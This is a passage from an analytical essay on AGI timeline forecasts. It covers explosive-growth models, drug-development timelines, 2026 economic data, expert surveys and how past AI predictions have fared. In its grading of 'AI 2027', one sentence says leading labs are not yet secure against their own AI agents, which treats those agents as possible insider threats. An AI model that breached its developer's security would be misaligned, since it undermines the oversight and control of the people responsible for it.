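Such an AI could also bypass slow companies by founding a competitor with no established practices to change, much as Uber entered the taxi market while disregarding taxi rules. Established companies would then have to adapt or lose their customers. In science, it could run a laboratory day and night, with robots or paid technicians doing the physical work.

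These routes would work best in markets that anyone can enter, such as software, translation or advertising. They would do much less for a power grid or a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. A more capable newcomer can't set up a rival system. New firms also need licences, premises and customers who trust them, and somebody has to be liable when they cause harm.

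The reply also depends on a kind of AI that didn't exist in late 2026. An assistant that retains little of what it learns at work has to be used as a tool, and companies have to reorganise around tools. If AI learns on the job as well as people do, the analogy with hiring becomes much stronger. When AI gains that ability may therefore matter more for the economy than when it takes over AI research, unless automating research quickly leads to AI that can learn on the job.

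### The case for explosive growth

Some aggressive forecasters expect AI to make the economy grow faster than any economy has before. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its previous yearly peak, about ten times the usual growth rate. They thought there was about an even chance of this happening by 2100. Erdil later argued that transformative AI is still decades away, so a forecaster can expect AI to take a long time and then change the economy very abruptly.

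Their first argument is about feedback. In a simple model,

output = technology × capital^b

Here capital means everything that investment can produce. Some of the output pays for research, which improves technology, with the returns to research *r* described earlier for software. Growth accelerates if

r + b > 1

For the American economy, r is about 0.32. Today b is only around 0.3, because investment can build machines but can't produce more workers, so the sum of r and b is well below 1. If AI can do people's work, investment in chips also adds labor. Doubling all the capital would then nearly double output, so b would approach 1 and the condition would hold by a wide margin.

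The second argument doesn't need better technology. Companies could simply build AI workers much faster than the human population grows. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth passes 30% if

yearly cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

At a savings rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Their estimate for running AI with the computing power of a human brain was also about $15,000, so the condition was only just met. Other plausible estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, which would rule out explosive growth at 2023 prices. But the price of computing power was halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold gap would close in a little over eight years.

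The third argument concerns a single large jump. Suppose AI does some tasks almost for free and people move to the rest. If f is the share of tasks that AI still can't do cheaply, and tasks are about as hard to substitute for one another as studies of labour and machines suggest, output rises by a factor of 1/f²:

| Share of tasks AI does | Output multiplied by | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
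|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 90% | 100 | 58% | 17% |

The same formula also leads to the main objection, which economists call *weak links*. As in AI research, the slowest step sets the pace, so nearly all of the gain comes at the end of automation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that AI is advancing very fast but argues that growth can't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, he writes, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist states the conclusion in the title of a 2026 piece, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*.

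*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies how automation affected past growth and uses the results to simulate the future. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) summarises the forecast as output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. A summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, puts the delay at 75 years.

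Much depends on how fast AI takes over new tasks, and the past may be a poor guide to that. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches only 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by then because it assumes earlier automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite weak links, as long as automation advances fast enough. The two camps largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about how many years it takes to get from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

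The table is also too optimistic because it assumes unlimited AI work. By the rough estimate given earlier, the chips bought worldwide by the end of 2025 could replace fewer than 100 million office workers. If AI could only increase the work done on each task tenfold, total output couldn't rise more than tenfold. Land and energy are also hard to expand quickly, and people may still prefer to get some services from other people.

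Regulation could also slow growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu thought it unlikely to prevent explosive growth for several decades. Britain once banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers to keep the industrial revolution at home, but smugglers defeated the ban. The incentives to evade limits on AI would be at least as strong. This argument is stronger against a permanent block than against a ten-year delay, which would be enough to make many conservative forecasts correct.

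### A new drug, step by step

Medicine shows how the same AI could be revolutionary at one step and almost irrelevant at another. The durations below are invented round numbers for a drug against a slow disease:

| Step | Without AI | With very capable AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design a molecule | 4 years | 3 months | Little |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | 1 year | Cells and animals need time to react |
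| Human trials | 7 years | 5 years | Patients must take the drug long enough to reveal benefits and harms |
| Approval | 1 year | 6 months | Officials must judge the evidence |
| Manufacture | 1 year | 9 months | Companies must build and inspect production lines |
| Total | 15 years | 7.5 years | |

AI makes the design work 16 times faster, but the drug reaches patients only twice as fast. If the AI started work in January 2028, patients would get the drug in mid-2035. Instantaneous design would save only three more months.

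AI could increase the number of new medicines by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, and AI raises that to three in ten. The same number of trials would then produce three times as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long. Companies could also run many more trials at once, if they could find enough patients.

The fixed steps can sometimes be shortened. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public within a year, in 2020, because governments paid for factories in advance and let companies overlap steps they normally do in sequence. Infections were also so common that the trials produced results quickly. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents companies from doing more testing in computer simulations. A simulation good enough to replace trials would remove the largest delay in the table, but researchers would first have to check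 it against a lot of human data, which takes years to collect.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. Conservative forecasters can fairly cite Hinton's statement as a failed prediction of rapid replacement. Mayo's experience is weaker evidence about AI that could do a radiologist's whole job, because each of its models does only a small part of that job.

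### Revenue, jobs and output by late 2026

The economic evidence is very uneven. AI companies are growing extremely fast, while the wider economy has changed little:

| Evidence | Figure | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $27 billion | Aggressive |
| American firms using AI, end of 2025 | 18% | Conservative |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs | 13% relative fall in employment | Aggressive, weakly |
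| Employment overall | Small and mixed effects | Conservative |
| American output per hour, over a year | Up 2.4%, against a long-run average of 2.2% | Conservative |
| American GDP, third quarter of 2026 | Up at a 4.3% annual rate, against an average of 3.1% | Neither, so far |

The two companies' annualized revenue is about $108 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world output. It would have to grow about 185-fold to match Erdil's $20 trillion estimate for the world's remote work. That would take until the middle of 2031 if revenue tripled every year, or until early 2034 if it doubled every year. Revenue may understate AI's effect, because competition could force companies to sell AI work for much less than the wages it replaces. Current revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, and an early transformation remains possible, but only if growth stays exceptionally fast for years.

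AI use is widespread but mostly light. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people surveyed used generative AI for work in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms that had adopted it. Adoption by firms had grown 68% in a year, which favours the aggressive forecasts. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Executives also report larger gains than the measurements show, according to *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Programmers in METR's trial similarly overestimated how much AI helped them.

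The most disputed figure, the fall in young people's employment, comes from a 2025 study of American data by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which Karger and colleagues review. Older workers in the same jobs were much less affected, and wages rose. This is consistent with companies hiring fewer beginners and keeping experienced staff. A Danish study found a similar fall, but the fall was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI is having some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and that most of the transition is probably still to come.

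American productivity grew at a revised annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the highest since 2020, but one quarter is too noisy to mean much. For the year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth of 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, then revised it to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If AI were the main cause, productivity should be rising faster in the industries that use it most. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, looked for this in July and found that industries more and less exposed to AI had kept to fairly consistent trends. Carollo and colleagues add that the recent improvement in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

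GDP is harder still to interpret, because building data centres raises it whether or not anybody uses AI productively. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in that quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives the later, higher estimate of GDP growth. But according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), much of the equipment was imported, so the boom added less to American output than the spending suggests. It also attributes most of the improvement on the previous quarter to companies producing goods they hadn't yet sold.

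### How soon a large effect should be visible

Weak effects in 2026 don't count heavily against the aggressive view, because a contribution that grows exponentially stays hidden until shortly before it becomes enormous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI's use added 0.1 percentage points to economic growth in 2026:

| Year | If the contribution triples every year | If it doubles every year |
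|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| 2028 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 2029 | 2.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 2030 | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |

In the faster case, economists could easily mistake AI's effect on the economy for normal variation until 2028, but it would be obvious in 2030. In the slower case, they might still be arguing about it in 2030.

The most extreme forecasts will be tested sooner. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns Aschenbrenner's predictions into a scenario where world output grows 15% in 2027 and 30% a year from 2028. Nothing in the figures for late 2026 suggests a jump of that size within a year. *AI 2027* allows more time, until about 2029, and AI inside its fictional company could become superhuman at research before national statistics changed at all.

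The first signs should therefore appear in narrower data than GDP. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI, and for a lasting change in hiring, layoffs or wages among exposed workers. If AI that can replace whole office workers arrives in 2027 or 2028, both signs should be clear by about 2029, since this AI needs little new equipment beyond the chips. If the AI arrives on time and neither sign has appeared by the end of 2030, institutions are probably limiting how fast it spreads, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If the AI itself is late, forecasters will learn almost nothing about diffusion from the absence of these signs.

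## How past forecasts and expert surveys have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but many of the people who make such forecasts have also made predictions about 2025 and 2026. Most of them underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and coding, and how much money it would earn. Some of the dates company leaders gave were too early. Almost everybody correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

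### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. It received responses from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. It published the 2024 results in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. It fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, when ChatGPT was in wide use.

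The wording of the question matters more than the year of the survey. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to fully automate every *occupation*, and the 2023 answers were much later:

| Event, in the 2023 survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The survey questions about tasks and occupations both concern what is technically possible, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap between the two forecasts. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz wondered whether researchers really expected the world to carry on as normal for generations after AI outperformed everyone at everything, including AI research. They more likely pictured different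 things when answering the two questions, perhaps benchmarks for "every task" and surgeons and teachers for "every occupation".

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range describes what researchers believe better than the often-quoted date of 2047. AI Impacts also advises readers in its *FAQ* to treat the dates as rough estimates.

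### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed the same panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its 339 experts, who answer alongside members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026.

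Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from different questions, but they make the experts' forecast look more conservative than the headline date.

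The experts' other answers look less conservative. The institute asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to an effect on the scale of agriculture and 11% to an even larger one. That makes about a 35% chance of something like transformative AI by 2040, while the AGI question implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. An average gives more weight to extreme answers than a median does, which may account for part of the difference. The rest is consistent with AI being transformative without being AGI.

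The panel also forecast the year in which most panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI itself arrives. A similar question caused confusion in the first round. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panellists to predict which one their colleagues would later choose as the best match, but it reported the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves. It revised the report after critics pointed out the difference, and a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

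The panel's forecasts of time horizons are the easiest to check. When the spring survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. The 2026 forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, while the 2030 forecast implies that the next doubling after 2026 would take around three years. The data showed no sign of such a sharp slowdown, and many panellists seem to have chosen a figure for each date intuitively instead of extending the trend. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

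### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress by the most and AI experts by less. The main results are these:

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
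| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

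Todd predicted faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but still predicted far too little. Other experts also underestimated progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an expert forecast that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030, and AI passed both levels within the first nine months of 2026.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

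The first reason affects how strong the scorecard is as evidence. If nearly all the forecasts depended on whether one trend would continue, the misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than five independent misses would be, because they are close to a single mistake.

Todd's title claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is also a little too broad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a different group's predictions for 2025 alone. The 421 respondents answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 (AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Their median forecasts were mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch AI describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional who expects human-level AI by 2040 and thinks the consequences might be horrible. People who followed the field closely could evidently predict its benchmarks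 a year ahead, though some of them answered after OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, which must have helped.

Todd's median forecast for the combined revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion a year. That looks high, although the actual figure could still fall within his range.

### Mathematics as a test

The worst miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. The seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize, are among the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on September 8, 2026, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

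The researchers' forecast was therefore about 28 years too late. Others were closer but still surprised. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. When Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

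People dispute how much credit AI deserves. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, reports that OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster give different accounts, and that all the work built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered. The dispute doesn't affect the panel's forecast, which counted help from AI. It barely affects the 2054 date either, since Todd says that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

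The 2054 date for AI solving a famous mathematical problem seemed inconsistent with an earlier forecast. A year before, AI Impacts' respondents had given 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, which would include solving such a problem. Researchers apparently answered each question separately, with a vague sense that both events were a generation away.

Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He objects to people who now find reasons why it doesn't count. His objection is fair against anyone who once used mathematics as the test, but weaker against Erdil, or Narayanan and Kapoor, who forecast late dates because work is messy and institutions are slow.

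The miss has two possible explanations, which are probably both partly true but have very different implications for AGI. Researchers may have underestimated the speed of AI in general, in which case their other dates are also much too late. Or they may have been wrong about mathematics in particular, because they assumed that a machine able to solve such a problem could do nearly everything else. Epoch AI's trials of its own work favour the second explanation, since the best models of autumn 2026 could not meet its standard for employees on one task. The time horizon and revenue figures favour the first, because they show that progress was also surprising outside mathematics.

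Even within mathematics, the record may be too short to extrapolate. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) expects AI to keep improving and calls it wishful thinking to suppose that AI companies will soon lose interest in mathematics. But it warns that people have poor mental models of what AI will be able to do next. It considers First Proof, a benchmark of unpublished problems from mathematicians' current work, the most comprehensive picture for research mathematics, but says the benchmark hasn't run long enough to support a meaningful projection.

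### Grading "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario, *AI 2027*, several times. In August 2026 it estimated that real events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

A pace of 75% on one measure means that nine months of progress in the scenario took a year in reality. The group estimates a pace for each prediction it can quantify, then combines the estimates. The result depends on which measures it includes and how it averages them. In an invented example, revenue is moving at 120% of the scenario's pace, data centres at 90% and coding uplift at 30%. The mean is 80% and the median 90%. Without coding uplift, the mean would be 105%.

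By August, the group had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise from its earlier figure of 65% may come from the change in measures.

Several predictions failed. The group says its biggest error was predicting that AI would become a far more prominent public issue. The survey it had chosen to track this showed no progress. In the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects and gives priority to acquiring chips, but this does not seem to have happened. The scenario's leading company is also secure against insiders and criminal hackers by then. The group doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached that level of security, because they are not yet secure against their own AI agents. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the leaders held up better. The Epoch Capabilities Index suggested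 a gap of about four months.

Critics object that benchmark scores and data centre construction dominate the average. AI's effect on its own development is the most important part of the scenario, and in the first grading it had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this figure is misleading because they have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025. From that lower starting point, they say, the effect grew at roughly the expected rate. They also point to revenue, which is hard to earn without a useful product. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

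I find the critics' objection strong for early 2026 but weaker since. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of progress, the measure that had lagged most, was five months ahead of the scenario. Their result depends on METR's assessment being right.

A more basic limit is that the grades so far cover only the first part of *AI 2027*, which forecasts fast progress along existing trends until early 2027. They don't cover the second part, which forecasts a leap to superintelligence. Someone could accept that progress has run at 90%, or even 110%, of the predicted pace and still reject the forecast of a leap.

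### Dates that came too early

Company leaders have made the opposite mistake. A website that tracks well-known predictions, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as failures. Three came from the heads of AI companies:

- Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
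- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The fourth forecast was Hinton's old one about radiologists. The only successful forecast was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

One success in five is not a fair estimate of how often such people are right, because the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. A different grader might also say that coding agents did join the workforce in 2025. The site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd, who looked at how late the events were, treats it as a modest error. He says a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

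*AI 2027* noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If Todd's correction also applies to longer forecasts, multiplying those five years by between one and three gives a date between 2030 and 2040. There is no strong reason to think that errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, but even 2040 is earlier than the medians in the expert surveys.

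On the economy, cautious forecasts did well. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. Many aggressive forecasters had also predicted no large effect by now, so this evidence counts only against people who expected mass unemployment by 2026.

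### What a good record is worth

A correct prediction should raise trust in a forecaster only to the extent that rival forecasters expected something else. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance the aggressive view gave the result / chance the conservative view gave it)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds between two forecasters. The aggressive one gave AI a 15% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The conservative one thought AI was improving slowly and gave it 1%. If AI solves one in time, the odds become 15 to 1, and the reader should be about 94% confident in the aggressive view. But if the conservative had expected rapid progress on checkable problems and slow progress on everything else, and had given the same event 12%, the reader's confidence should rise only to 56%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the real dispute. The results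 of 2025 and 2026 have badly damaged the case for late dates based on slow technical progress, but have hardly affected the case based on messy work or slow diffusion.

It is also unclear how to correct a long-range forecast for a short-range mistake. In 2025, experts expected AI to take about five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took little more than one. Subtracting that four-year error from their median forecast for AGI moves it from 2050 to 2046. Alternatively, if experts overestimate waiting times fivefold, the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 should be divided by five, which gives about 2031. The two corrections differ by 15 years. The larger one is too aggressive for a forecast that covers every office job, because FrontierMath consists of problems with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest. The panel had also seen some of this progress before it chose 2050. But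 the smaller correction makes sense only if experts misjudged a single event and got the underlying speed right, which the other results make hard to believe.

Cotra's forecasts show that predictions about time horizons and about automation can be only loosely connected. By March 2026, she had raised her time-horizon forecast for the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She still put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026 at about 10%, because she thought research also needed judgment and creativity, at which AI still seemed worse than people. The increase in her time-horizon forecast may have been too large, since METR's November result was closer to 40 hours.

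### Incentives and selection

Each side can attribute the other's views to self-interest. Company leaders raise money by promising that AGI is close, and people who work on AI risk attract more attention if the risk is urgent. Some sceptics have built reputations on criticising language models, and LeCun and Sutton have founded companies to pursue other methods.

The record only partly supports these explanations. Company leaders did err towards early dates, as one would expect from their incentives. But superforecasters have no comparable stake, and according to Todd they did worse. Leaders also see unreleased models, so an early date may reflect private information as well as salesmanship, and outsiders can't easily tell which. It makes sense to discount leaders' dates somewhat, but not to assume that very late dates are right.

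The superforecasters' errors probably have more to do with the fact that they qualified mainly by forecasting geopolitics, where a forecaster who expects next year to resemble this one is usually right. The same habit leads to large errors when the quantity being forecast doubles every few months. They seem to be adjusting, since between mid-2025 and spring 2026 they raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts did.

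Selection could also distort the surveys, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on AI safety and to answer questions about it. This clearly matters for the AI Digest respondents that Epoch AI scored, but it matters less for AI Impacts. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, offered to pay them and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part, and only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer, and they expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample might have given a slightly *earlier* date.

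Forecasters have changed their minds in both directions, which is perhaps the best evidence that incentives alone don't explain their forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks named forecasters, who generally moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and later ones in 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. People who only wanted attention would have been unlikely to announce in 2025 that AGI was further away than they had thought. But because the dates have moved this far in step with new models, they also depend heavily on how impressive the most recent release was, and another quiet year like 2025 could move many of them later.
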